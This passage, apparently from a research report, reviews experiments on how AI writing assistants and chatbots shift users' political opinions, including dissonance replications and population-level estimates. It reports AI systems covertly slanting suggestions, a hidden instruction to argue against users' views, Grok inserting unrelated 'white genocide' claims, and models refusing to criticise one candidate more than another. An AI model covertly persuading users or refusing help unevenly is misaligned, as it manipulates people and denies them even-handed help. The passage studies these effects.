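Both could reject any suggestion, but they couldn't see the ones the assistant never made. Suppose a resident is undecided about rent control, believing that it protects tenants from sudden increases and keeps neighbours together, but also that it discourages building and leads landlords to neglect repairs. An assistant suggests only the first two points. The resident agrees with both, accepts them, adds a story about a neighbour and reaches the word limit. The resident believes every sentence in the finished letter, but it argues for rent control and leaves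 out both objections.

The larger experiment found a similar lack of awareness. Only 10 percent of people who shared the assistant's view thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those it contradicted, 30 percent thought so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. A slant is hard to spot in suggestions one agrees with. About a third of the first group said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of the second, so the group that noticed the slant more often reported being influenced less often.

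Researchers who study the news call a similar effect agenda-setting. When news organisations cover an issue prominently, the public comes to see it as important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed that the press may rarely succeed in telling people what to think but is very successful in telling them what to think about. *Reactive Writers* suggests that writing assistants can work in the same way. If an assistant often suggested sentences about evictions and rarely any about construction, evictions could come to dominate the letters page even if nobody's opinion of them had changed. People can compare newspapers' front pages, but an assistant's suggestions appear privately, just when the writer is looking for the next idea.

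### A slant that nobody intended

The researchers in these experiments steered their assistants to lean one way, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) did not steer theirs in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others had inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

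The instructions to the model gave the topic and asked for short completions that fitted the text, but didn't mention culture. In a preliminary check, the researchers added the words "Give American suggestions" and the model behaved the same way, starting with Western suggestions and offering Indian ones once the text had an Indian context. During the experiment, the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

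Agarwal and colleagues compared the texts using a similarity score, where a higher number means two texts are more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions. A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right for 90.6 percent of texts written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the emails, where writers can't be identified by the food or festivals they mention, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not far above guessing.

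To find out which group's writing had moved towards the other's, the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and then Americans who had suggestions with Indians who didn't. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. American texts also became more like one another. So part of the change was a move by both groups towards generic prose, with an additional shift towards American writing among the Indians. For example, Indians who had suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings when describing Diwali, and less about worship.

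The evidence for the size of this effect is weaker than the statistics make it seem, because the main test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as separate observations although only 118 people wrote them. There is even less evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians who wrote with suggestions picked sushi as a favourite food, and none who wrote without them did. Three of the 24 Indians without suggestions chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 with them, which is nearly the same share.

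The tool also helped Indians less, even though it refused neither group, because its initial suggestions suited the other group better. Both groups wrote faster with it, but Indians accepted more suggestions, edited them in more of their texts and gained less speed from each one they accepted.

The study shows that a model can have a consistent default that nobody asked for, and that writers drift towards it even when they can override it by typing a few more words. The Yelp keyboard's suggestions had also leaned positive without anyone planning it. None of the study's four tasks was political, so it can't show that an ordinary assistant moves people towards a position on housing or abortion.

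### Replications and weaker results

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people, that tested the main finding on other issues. Again, both what people wrote and their later survey answers moved towards the assistant's position. Other studies of writing with AI have had more mixed results.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in students' writing, describes an earlier experiment in which German-speaking students reviewed one another's work with AI suggestions. Neither the suggestions nor the students' writing showed significant gender bias. The paper points out that this is weak evidence that biased suggestions don't affect writing, because the assistant had no measurable bias to pass on. It repeats the design in English with an assistant that does have a measurable gender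 bias.

A 2026 study of story writing by Baumler and Daumé found that stereotypes persisted in people's stories even when the model suggested words that went against them. A single suggested word may be too little to overcome a writer's own habits. The Yelp experiment's raters likewise found no clear lean in single-word suggestions, only in whole phrases. A keyboard that offers one word at a time may therefore influence an argument much less than an assistant that offers complete sentences.

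*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared people's answers to analytical questions with the AI suggestions they had seen. With AI help, people's answers matched the suggestions more closely in wording, structure and sentiment. They also tended to be closer in overall meaning, but that increase wasn't consistently significant. People can apparently borrow an assistant's phrases and outline without clearly adopting its content. That would be a milder effect on public argument than the one Jakesch and colleagues found, but their assistant promoted a position, and the tasks were different.

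### Suggestions at the cursor and drafts on request

Ruth and Tom asked a chat assistant for an article, but most of the evidence above comes from suggestions that appeared while people were typing. There are reasons to expect a requested draft to have a smaller effect. A person who opens a chat has usually decided which side to argue, and says so in the request. The assistant also doesn't interrupt the search for a first idea, and the interviews in *Reactive Writers* suggest that much of the influence of suggestions as people type depends on that interruption. A user can also read a whole draft at once and see what is missing.

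There are also reasons to expect the effect to be larger. A draft supplies all the arguments, their order and the tone, while an inline suggestion supplies a sentence. Ruth has decided she supports rent control, but may not have decided whether her article should be about elderly tenants, profiteering landlords or the cost of living. If she asks for a draft before thinking about it, the assistant makes that choice for her.

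An assistant can add bias to a draft even when the user has supplied the opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) estimates the bias that several language models add when they improve people's social media posts or draft new ones, separately from the opinions the models state when asked directly. An audit of stated opinions alone could miss bias that a model adds when someone asks it only to tidy up a post.

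*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* offers the most direct comparison between Ruth's kind of help and Tom's. People's texts resembled the AI suggestion most closely when it was a complete answer, and less closely when it was an outline. If the same is true of political articles, Ruth's finished draft would influence her article's argument more than Tom's bullet points would influence his.

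## Whether writers come to believe what they were helped to write

A slanted assistant can change the article Ruth publishes without changing what she thinks. In the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, opinions did shift, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the design couldn't separate the effect of writing the arguments from that of reading them. Several of the researchers then helped run two more experiments that addressed this problem and covered more issues. The preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes both. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published the final version in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

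### Half a point on standardised testing

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group had inline suggestions, each about 24 words long, from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that the researchers set up to favour testing. A third group wrote without suggestions but first read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

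According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who wrote alone. The answers ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". About 30 percent of the people who had the suggestions hadn't accepted any suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. The fixed list had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

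Converting the shift to standard deviations requires assuming how widely opinions were spread. If "nearly half a point" means 0.45 and the standard deviation was 1.25, as in the rent-control example, the effect was 0.36 SD. The standard deviation on a five-point scale can't exceed 2, which is its value when half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 5. So the effect was at least 0.22 SD, about the same as the shift in opinions on social media, and it was probably larger.

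In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned conservative on some issues and liberal on others. In one example from Science News, a writer answering the question "Should the death penalty be illegal?" had typed "In my view,", and the assistant suggested adding that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

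The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks before the task. They warned some people about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. The opinions of people who used the assistant again shifted towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone didn't. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift, which surprised the team because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

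Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most of them completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Their denials are weak evidence against a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because participants can't observe what they would have thought without the assistant.

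### What each comparison rules out

People who wrote alone had thought about the same issue, written about it and answered the same survey, so none of those things explains the difference between the groups. In the second experiment, their average opinion was the same as it had been weeks before, so the news probably wasn't pushing everyone in one direction. But the average could have stayed the same while supporters and opponents both became more certain, so this doesn't show that writing alone changes nobody's mind.

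The earlier survey also showed that, in the second experiment, the people with the assistant had changed their views and the others hadn't, whereas the gap in the first experiment could have arisen because people who wrote alone turned against testing. Because several weeks had passed since the survey, people were also less likely to feel bound by their first answers.

If the suggestions worked only by telling people things they didn't know, the fixed list of the same arguments should have worked as well. The list had a weaker effect, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the assistant's views into their own writing.

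That is plausible, but the list differed from the suggestions in other ways. People read the list once, before they started, and could skim it. The suggestions came one at a time, fitted the sentence in progress, and arrived when the writer was looking for something to say. A closer comparison would show a second person the same suggestions at the same moments without letting them write. If that person's opinion shifted just as much, writing wouldn't be necessary for the shift.

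The shift among people who accepted no suggestions shows that an assistant can influence writers who use none of its words. But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who rejected them all may have differed from the rest to begin with. Opponents of testing had the most reason to reject suggestions in its favour, which would make the true effect on this group larger than it appears. Firm supporters who already had their own arguments may also have rejected them, which would make the true effect smaller.

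Participants might also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. The unrelated survey questions make this less likely, and so does the failure of the warnings. Someone who has just been told that the assistant is biased can easily guess the point of the study, and would probably try to look independent. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying of the warnings that "nothing helped". However, with 1,097 people divided among several groups, the study could easily have missed a small reduction in the assistant's influence.

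### Three explanations for the shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team hadn't designed the experiments to identify the mental process behind the shift. She named three possibilities, all from older research on how behaviour affects opinions.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Someone who half believes the death penalty should be legal, but has just written that it should be illegal, can relieve this discomfort by moving their opinion towards what they wrote.

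According to self-perception theory, people work out their own opinions partly by noticing what they do, as an onlooker would, and this involves no discomfort. A person who isn't sure what they think about fracking looks back at three paragraphs in favour of it and concludes that they must be in favour.

The third possibility is biased scanning. Someone writing in favour of testing searches their memory for good things about it, and these are then the first things to come to mind in the survey. Similarly, an interviewee in *Reactive Writers* said the suggestions had convinced them that social media had more drawbacks than benefits, and added, "I started thinking less about the pros". The study also found that people who wrote with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

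Two results from the new experiments fit biased scanning somewhat better than the other explanations. First, people who accepted no suggestions still shifted their views. A rejected suggestion can still put an argument in someone's mind, but it leaves no borrowed sentence for them to feel uncomfortable about or draw conclusions from. Second, the warnings failed. A warning lets people blame the assistant for what they wrote, which should ease dissonance and make the text a poorer guide to what they really think, but it doesn't remove the arguments from memory.

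Neither result is decisive. *Reactive Writers* found that suggestions also affect the sentences people type themselves, so even those who accepted none may have written essays that leaned toward the assistant's view. And if people didn't believe the warning applied to them, they wouldn't have used it as an excuse.

All three explanations also imply that writers who rebut unwelcome suggestions should become more convinced of their original view. Some writers may therefore have moved away from the assistant's view even when the average shift was towards it.

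### Arguing for something you don't believe

Evidence that people can talk themselves into an opinion is much older than writing assistants. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) begins with two studies that Janis and King published in 1954 and 1956. People who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved towards that view, and moved further than people who only heard the speech. Improvising also changed opinions more than reading a prepared speech aloud. The difference between improvising and reading aloud resembles the difference between writing an article and submitting one that an assistant wrote.

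Festinger and Carlsmith then tested whether the reason for speaking matters. Participants did tedious tasks and agreed to tell another person that the tasks were enjoyable. According to *The effects of behaviour on attitudes* (2011), a summary of the experiment, those offered $1 to do this later had a higher opinion of the tasks than those offered $20. Their opinion was also higher than that of people who hadn't had to say anything.

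Dissonance explains this well, because $20 is a good reason to say something untrue and $1 isn't, so only the people paid $1 had discomfort to relieve. Self-perception also explains it, since an onlooker would be more inclined to believe praise from someone paid $1 than from someone paid $20. Biased scanning explains it less well, because both groups had to find nice things to say about the same tasks.

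Later researchers usually varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They told some people to write an essay against their own opinion, and asked others to write it while stressing that they could refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that opinions will change more among people who felt free to refuse, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. Many small studies reported this. One from 1983, with ten students in each group, found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, several times larger than is typical in social psychology.

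In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated that study, with changes, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students. At nearly every university, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed.

Two groups had five minutes to write arguments in favour of the fee rise, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter told one group that taking part was completely up to them and had them sign a form, and told the other simply to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to examine. Most students had rated their agreement with the fee rise at least a week earlier, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

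| What students wrote | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Average opinion beforehand | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for higher fees, told to write | 4.44 | 1.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions for other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 1.62 | +0.47 |

After writing, students who had freely chosen to argue for higher fees differed from those given no choice by only 0.03 standard deviations (SD), with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero. Those who had chosen were 0.26 SD more favourable to the rise than students who wrote about something else, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.34. These results support the simpler finding that people move towards what they argue, but not dissonance theory's central prediction that they move further when they choose freely to argue it.

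The effect held up but was modest. The students who had argued for higher fees still opposed them, at about 2.6 out of 9. Their opinions had risen by one point, but those of students who never argued for the rise also went up by nearly half a point. Some of that smaller change may have come from hearing that a committee was considering the rise, or from starting so near the bottom of the scale that there was little room to move except up. A study that only compared opinions before and after writing would have made the effect look roughly twice as large.

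Vaidis and colleagues also excluded 411 students who seemed to have worked out the purpose of the study, in case they gave the answers they thought were expected. The main analysis kept students who refused to write the essay or argued against the rise instead, because students with the strongest opinions are the most likely to do this, and dropping them would have exaggerated the effect. Leaving them out in a second analysis raised the effect only from 0.26 to 0.31 SD.

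Critics have defended the dissonance explanation by pointing out that the students who were told to write rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale. These students may also have felt responsible for their essays, in which case both groups experienced dissonance. Members of the team reply in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies reported higher feelings of freedom in the equivalent group and still claimed support for the theory. None of the earlier studies they list had more than about 70 people per group, and most had fewer than 25. They agree that one failed prediction doesn't disprove the whole theory.

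The evidence from the students' feelings is also inconclusive. Those who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the others, which dissonance theory predicts but self-perception theory doesn't. But the most uncomfortable students were the least favourable to the rise afterwards, although dissonance theory implies that discomfort should have made them more favourable. Perhaps the firmest opponents disliked the task most. Vaidis and colleagues can't rule out self-persuasion that involves no discomfort.

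They also cite research suggesting that self-persuasion works better when the arguments come easily. If an assistant readily gives Ruth good arguments for rent control, she may take that as a sign that the case is strong. If it gives Tom only a thin outline of the case against, that case could seem weak to him. But people who know that the assistant is doing the work may not read anything into how easy it was. Nobody has tested this with an AI.

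### What this implies for refusals

The suggestion experiments varied what the assistant proposed, but the assistant was always willing to help. The participants who wrote alone are the closest comparison to users who were refused help, and in the second experiment their average opinion didn't change. So the experiments don't show that refusing Tom would change his opinion. They are relevant only if the refusal changes what he writes or leads him to write nothing.

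The three explanations make different predictions about what would happen to his opposition to rent control.

| Explanation | Tom gives up | Tom writes the article alone | Tom writes a hedged article from the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | He may decide the issue isn't that important | More convinced, to justify the effort | Moves towards the concessions he made |
| Self-perception | He concludes that he can't feel very strongly | He concludes that he feels strongly | He concludes that he is a moderate |
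| Biased scanning | No change | More convinced, with his own arguments in mind | Less convinced, with both sides in mind |

The explanations differ mainly about people who give up. All of them suggest that a refusal could strengthen the opinion of someone who carries on, and that partial help could weaken it. Partial help is also the closest match to the experiments, because the assistant supplies content that leans away from the user's side, while a flat refusal gives the user no arguments to absorb. If Tom's outline includes four reasons to support rent control and he works them into his article, his position is much like that of someone who receives slanted suggestions.

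Ruth's draft agrees with the opinion she already held, so she has little dissonance to resolve. Vaidis and colleagues expect that arguing for one's own opinion can strengthen it, so their comparison group wrote about other policies instead of arguing against higher fees. But a five-point scale can't measure that strengthening in someone who already answers 5. Her draft is also closer to Janis and King's prepared speech than to an improvised one, unless she rewrites it.

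A rough calculation, with partly invented numbers, shows how large the effect of refusals on belief could be. Suppose that writing an article against rent control strengthens an opponent's view by 0.26 SD, borrowing the effect from the tuition study. Suppose also that a refusal lowers the share of people who finish from 80 to 50 percent, as in the consultation example. The average refused opponent then misses out on

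0.30 × 0.26 ≈ 0.08 SD

of added conviction. If the assistant refuses one opponent in five, the average across all the opponents who asked is about 0.016 SD. Even an experiment that refused everybody in one group would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.08.

The borrowed figure is probably too high, because the students were moving away from an extreme position and Tom would be moving further into one. It also comes from a survey taken straight after the writing, as do the results of both experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Surveys taken that soon can't measure whether such shifts last for weeks. Biased scanning gives some reason to expect them to fade, since other arguments will come back to mind.

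The suggestion experiments may also overstate how much an ordinary assistant changes writers' opinions, because the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a consistent bias. An assistant that follows the writer's lead, as models tend to do by default, would confirm opinions more than it changed them. But the models in the experiments were old, and newer ones may write more convincing suggestions.

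The calculation also assumes that people persuade themselves equally whether they write alone or with a draft. If Janis and King's result carries over, writing alone should persuade them more. Since 80 percent of opponents finish with help and 50 percent finish without it, the average effect is the same with or without help if writing alone persuades people 1.6 times as much (0.80 ÷ 0.50). If the ratio is higher, refusals would leave opponents of rent control with fewer articles in the paper but, on average, more convinced that they are right.

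## How large the effect is in ordinary use and across a population

The co-writing experiments moved opinions by up to half a point on a five-point scale, but they measured them minutes after people had written about a subject the researchers chose. Outside an experiment, people decide whether to discuss politics with an assistant, and most don't. Any change in opinion could then fade over the weeks before a vote.

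### An early experiment with voters

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied uneven replies from AI models about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the presumptive candidates for president, and the effect of those replies on voters. They asked 18 models about each man's policies on 45 topics, repeating every question ten times.

| Question about the candidate's policies | Refused, Biden | Refused, Trump | Average length, Biden | Average length, Trump |
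|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the positive effects? | 15.8% | 21.0% | 170 words | 147 words |
| What are the negative effects? | 35.6% | 16.9% | 144 words | 165 words |

The models refused to criticise Biden's policies about twice as often as Trump's. The prompts aren't truly paired, because the two men had different policies and records, and the models may have had more to write about some of these than others. That could explain a twenty-word difference in length more easily than a gap of 19 percentage points in refusals.

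The researchers then had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. Another 240 wrote down their thoughts without an AI. Nobody had instructed the models to persuade anyone. Before and after the task, each participant divided 100 points between the two candidates. Biden's average among those who talked to a model rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with people who wrote alone, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

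Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which sounds much larger. But they counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. They also compared the same people before and after, without subtracting any change among those who wrote alone.

Nearly a quarter of the neutral participants moved to Biden. Trump's supporters raised Biden's share from 8.1 to 10.6 points on average, although the model annoyed some so much that they supported Trump more firmly. The experiment can't show whether the models' unevenness caused the change, because the conversations also gave participants ordinary information about policies. The models are now several generations old, and every participant had to discuss the election, whether or not they would have raised it themselves.

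### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues dropped that requirement. In the summer of 2026 they recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them a chat assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

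- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI).
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, followed at the end by one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to add one or two sentences about UBI to conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes or poverty. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if the remark would seem out of place. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have settled views on it and because it fits many everyday subjects. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

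After eight weeks, the hidden instruction had shifted opinions towards the assistant's side by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about zero to 0.069 SD. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated the survey question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. The hidden instruction changed the vote by 1 percentage point, with an interval that included zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

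The assistant had few opportunities to bring up UBI and mentioned it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group hadn't encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the group had seen at least one mention of UBI. People whose assistant argued for UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose assistant argued against it.

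### The effect on people who saw the argument

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40 percent who never saw a mention. If they were unaffected, the average effect on the other 60 percent was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues get a slightly higher figure, 0.068 SD, because they count only conversations in which a mention of UBI supported the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divide by 0.51.

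Both figures are less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so a lack of openings can't be the main reason the result was weak. If the 51% who got the argument had each moved by 0.36 SD, the group's average shift would have been about 0.18 SD, roughly five times the actual shift. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

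Fading over time probably contributed as well. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD. Among those who had done so in the seven days before it, the effect was 0.059 SD. But people chose what to talk about and when, so those who discussed money the day before the survey may have differed from the others.

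A company could instruct its assistant to argue harder or more often, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Even the experiment's restrained instruction made people rate the assistant about 0.12 or 0.13 SD higher on both bias and intent to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it.

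### When the user raises the subject

None of this tests uneven help directly. The hidden instruction made the assistant add an argument that nobody had requested, but the assistant didn't refuse to help anyone or give one side a thinner draft. The result mainly shows how hard it is for an assistant to bring up a political subject unprompted. That difficulty doesn't arise with Tom, because he asked for an article about rent control. He will also pay more attention to an 800-word article than to a remark about basic income at the end of an answer about his household budget.

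In July 2026, before the main study, Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment that comes closer to his situation. They randomly assigned participants' assistants one of two instructions about social media and mental health: argue for the benefits and don't volunteer any harms, or give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss the subject with the assistant, so everyone had a reason to raise it. The favourable instruction shifted opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, and by 0.101 SD three weeks later. That is about three times the effect of a passing mention of UBI and half the effect of the open conversation.

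Answers to the five questions behind that average shifted by different amounts. Agreement that too much social media harms young people's mental health fell by 0.18 SD, and agreement that scientists consider it harmful fell by 0.19 SD. But agreement that social media does more good than harm rose by only 0.07 SD, and support for banning it for children under 16 didn't change significantly. People seem to have accepted claims about the evidence without changing their minds much about what the government should do, which is the kind of question a vote on rent control decides.

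People who are paid to discuss a subject may also be easier to influence than people who care enough to write about it. The main experiment gives mixed evidence on this. The hidden instruction was no less effective on people with firmer views about UBI, while the open conversation may have been slightly less effective on them. So Tom's firm opposition to rent control may not protect him, though even a firm survey answer about UBI may not reflect a well-formed opinion.

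### Whether repetition strengthens the effect

A person who uses an assistant for years might receive the same slant hundreds of times. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested the effect of repetition on 1,488 undecided American voters, using simulated versions of Google search, X and the voice assistant Alexa. Some participants saw three successive rounds of content that favoured one candidate and stated their voting preference after each round. The table shows the percentage increase in the number of people inclined to vote for the favoured candidate.

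| Simulated service | After one exposure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| X | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

These percentages are relative increases in the number of people who favoured a candidate, not percentage points. If 50 out of 100 people favoured a candidate at first, a 14.3 percent increase would bring the total to about 57. The effect grew with each exposure on all three services, but the third exposure added less than the second. Repetition also makes a slant easier to notice. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which used simulated Alexa answers, 4.9 percent of participants suspected bias after one slanted answer and 40.7 percent after six.

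Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people can pick up an AI's bias by repeatedly seeing its answers. In each of 300 rounds, participants looked briefly at 12 faces, judged whether they were sad or happy on average, and then saw an AI's answer, which was "sad" too often. Half the sets were sad. The share that participants judged sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of rounds to 61.4 percent in the last. Participants' judgements didn't become more biased when the answers came from other people instead of the AI.

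The field experiment found no such growth. Velez and colleagues asked one question about UBI every week, and the difference between the groups stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. They had used conversations from before the experiment to predict which participants would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more than the bottom third's.

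The number and spacing of the exposures probably explain much of the difference between the laboratory and field results. Laboratory participants saw one-sided content three times in a row, or 300 answers from a biased AI, with no chance to forget them or hear anything else. Field participants got only two or three remarks over eight weeks. Judging unfamiliar faces also differs from having an opinion about a public issue, because people have no prior view of the faces and get no other information about them.

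Someone who regularly asks an assistant for help with political writing would fall between these extremes. Suppose each request shifts the person's opinion by *a*, and a fraction *r* of any shift survives until the next request. The total shift then levels off at

*a* ÷ (1 − *r*)

In the social media experiment, about 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks. If a person asked every three weeks, the total effect would therefore level off at 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times the effect of one request. A person who asked once a year would gain almost nothing from repetition, because each shift would disappear before the next request. This estimate holds only if later requests work as well as the first. The field results don't support that assumption, so 2.5 should be treated as an upper limit.

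### What is left after a few weeks

The social media effect kept shrinking. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD five to eight weeks after the first measurement. By the last survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD, at most about a sixth of the original effect, and no longer statistically significant. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first result was small, so they can't say how long the UBI effects lasted.

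Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that the effects of a more forceful treatment faded more slowly. Their chatbot openly argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the same reduced college fees as other state residents. Opinions on a set of related questions moved by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points, or 57 percent, remained five weeks later. But support for the policy itself was up by about 13 percentage points at first and only about 5 points by the second survey. A video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same effect and faded at almost the same rate, so the fading isn't specific to AI.

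A slant matters most, then, if people encounter it shortly before they have to decide, which is also when they are most likely to ask about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compared American states that held primary elections in May 2026 with states that voted later. The primaries raised the share of Claude conversations about politics by roughly 20 percent. A letter that Tom writes in the last week before the November election could still be fresh in his mind when he votes, while an article he writes in the spring may have little effect on his vote.

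### How many people ask

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's February survey also found that 42 percent of adults use chatbots to find information and 38 percent of employed adults use them for tasks at work (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, 13 percent of adults said they use them for news (Pew Research Center, 2026).

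Shortly before the midterms, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8 percent of U.S. adults were doing this. They made up 15 percent of chatbot users, and the share was higher among adults under 50 (11 percent) than among older adults (4 percent), according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Two in five of them, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were going further and recommending candidates, and that they were getting facts about voting wrong.

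Other polls give higher figures because their questions are broader. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll in which 15 percent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56 percent of adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44 percent may do so occasionally.

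Politics makes up a small part of what people discuss with an assistant. Free Systems put it at about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May, about the same share as home furnishing. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September, when 0.51 percent of conversations were about elections or voting and 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. Tom's request might count only in the broader category. These figures are compatible with the surveys, because someone who asks one question about a ballot and two hundred about other things still counts as a person who uses AI for elections.

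Most of these conversations don't produce a political text. According to Free Systems, nearly half ended in an explanation, over a fifth in an analysis or summary, and 3 percent in advice. At most about three in ten ended in anything else, including drafts of articles and letters, though some requests for drafts may be classified as writing instead of politics.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many people use AI to write political arguments, or of how many letters, public comments and posts AI has helped to write. These missing counts matter most for estimating the effect on public argument. In the rent-control example, everyone asked an assistant for help, and uneven refusals raised the supporters' share of comments to 51.9 percent. If only three in ten people on each side had asked, the share would have been 50.8 percent.

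### A low and a high estimate

Chen and colleagues build on an older idea from political science, that people must first receive a message and then accept it. Multiplying the steps together gives a rough estimate of the effect on an election:

votes changed = *N* × *u* × *e* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of voters who use an assistant, *u* is the share of them who use it on the issue, *e* is the share of that group whose vote would change, and *p* is the share of the effect that remains on election day.

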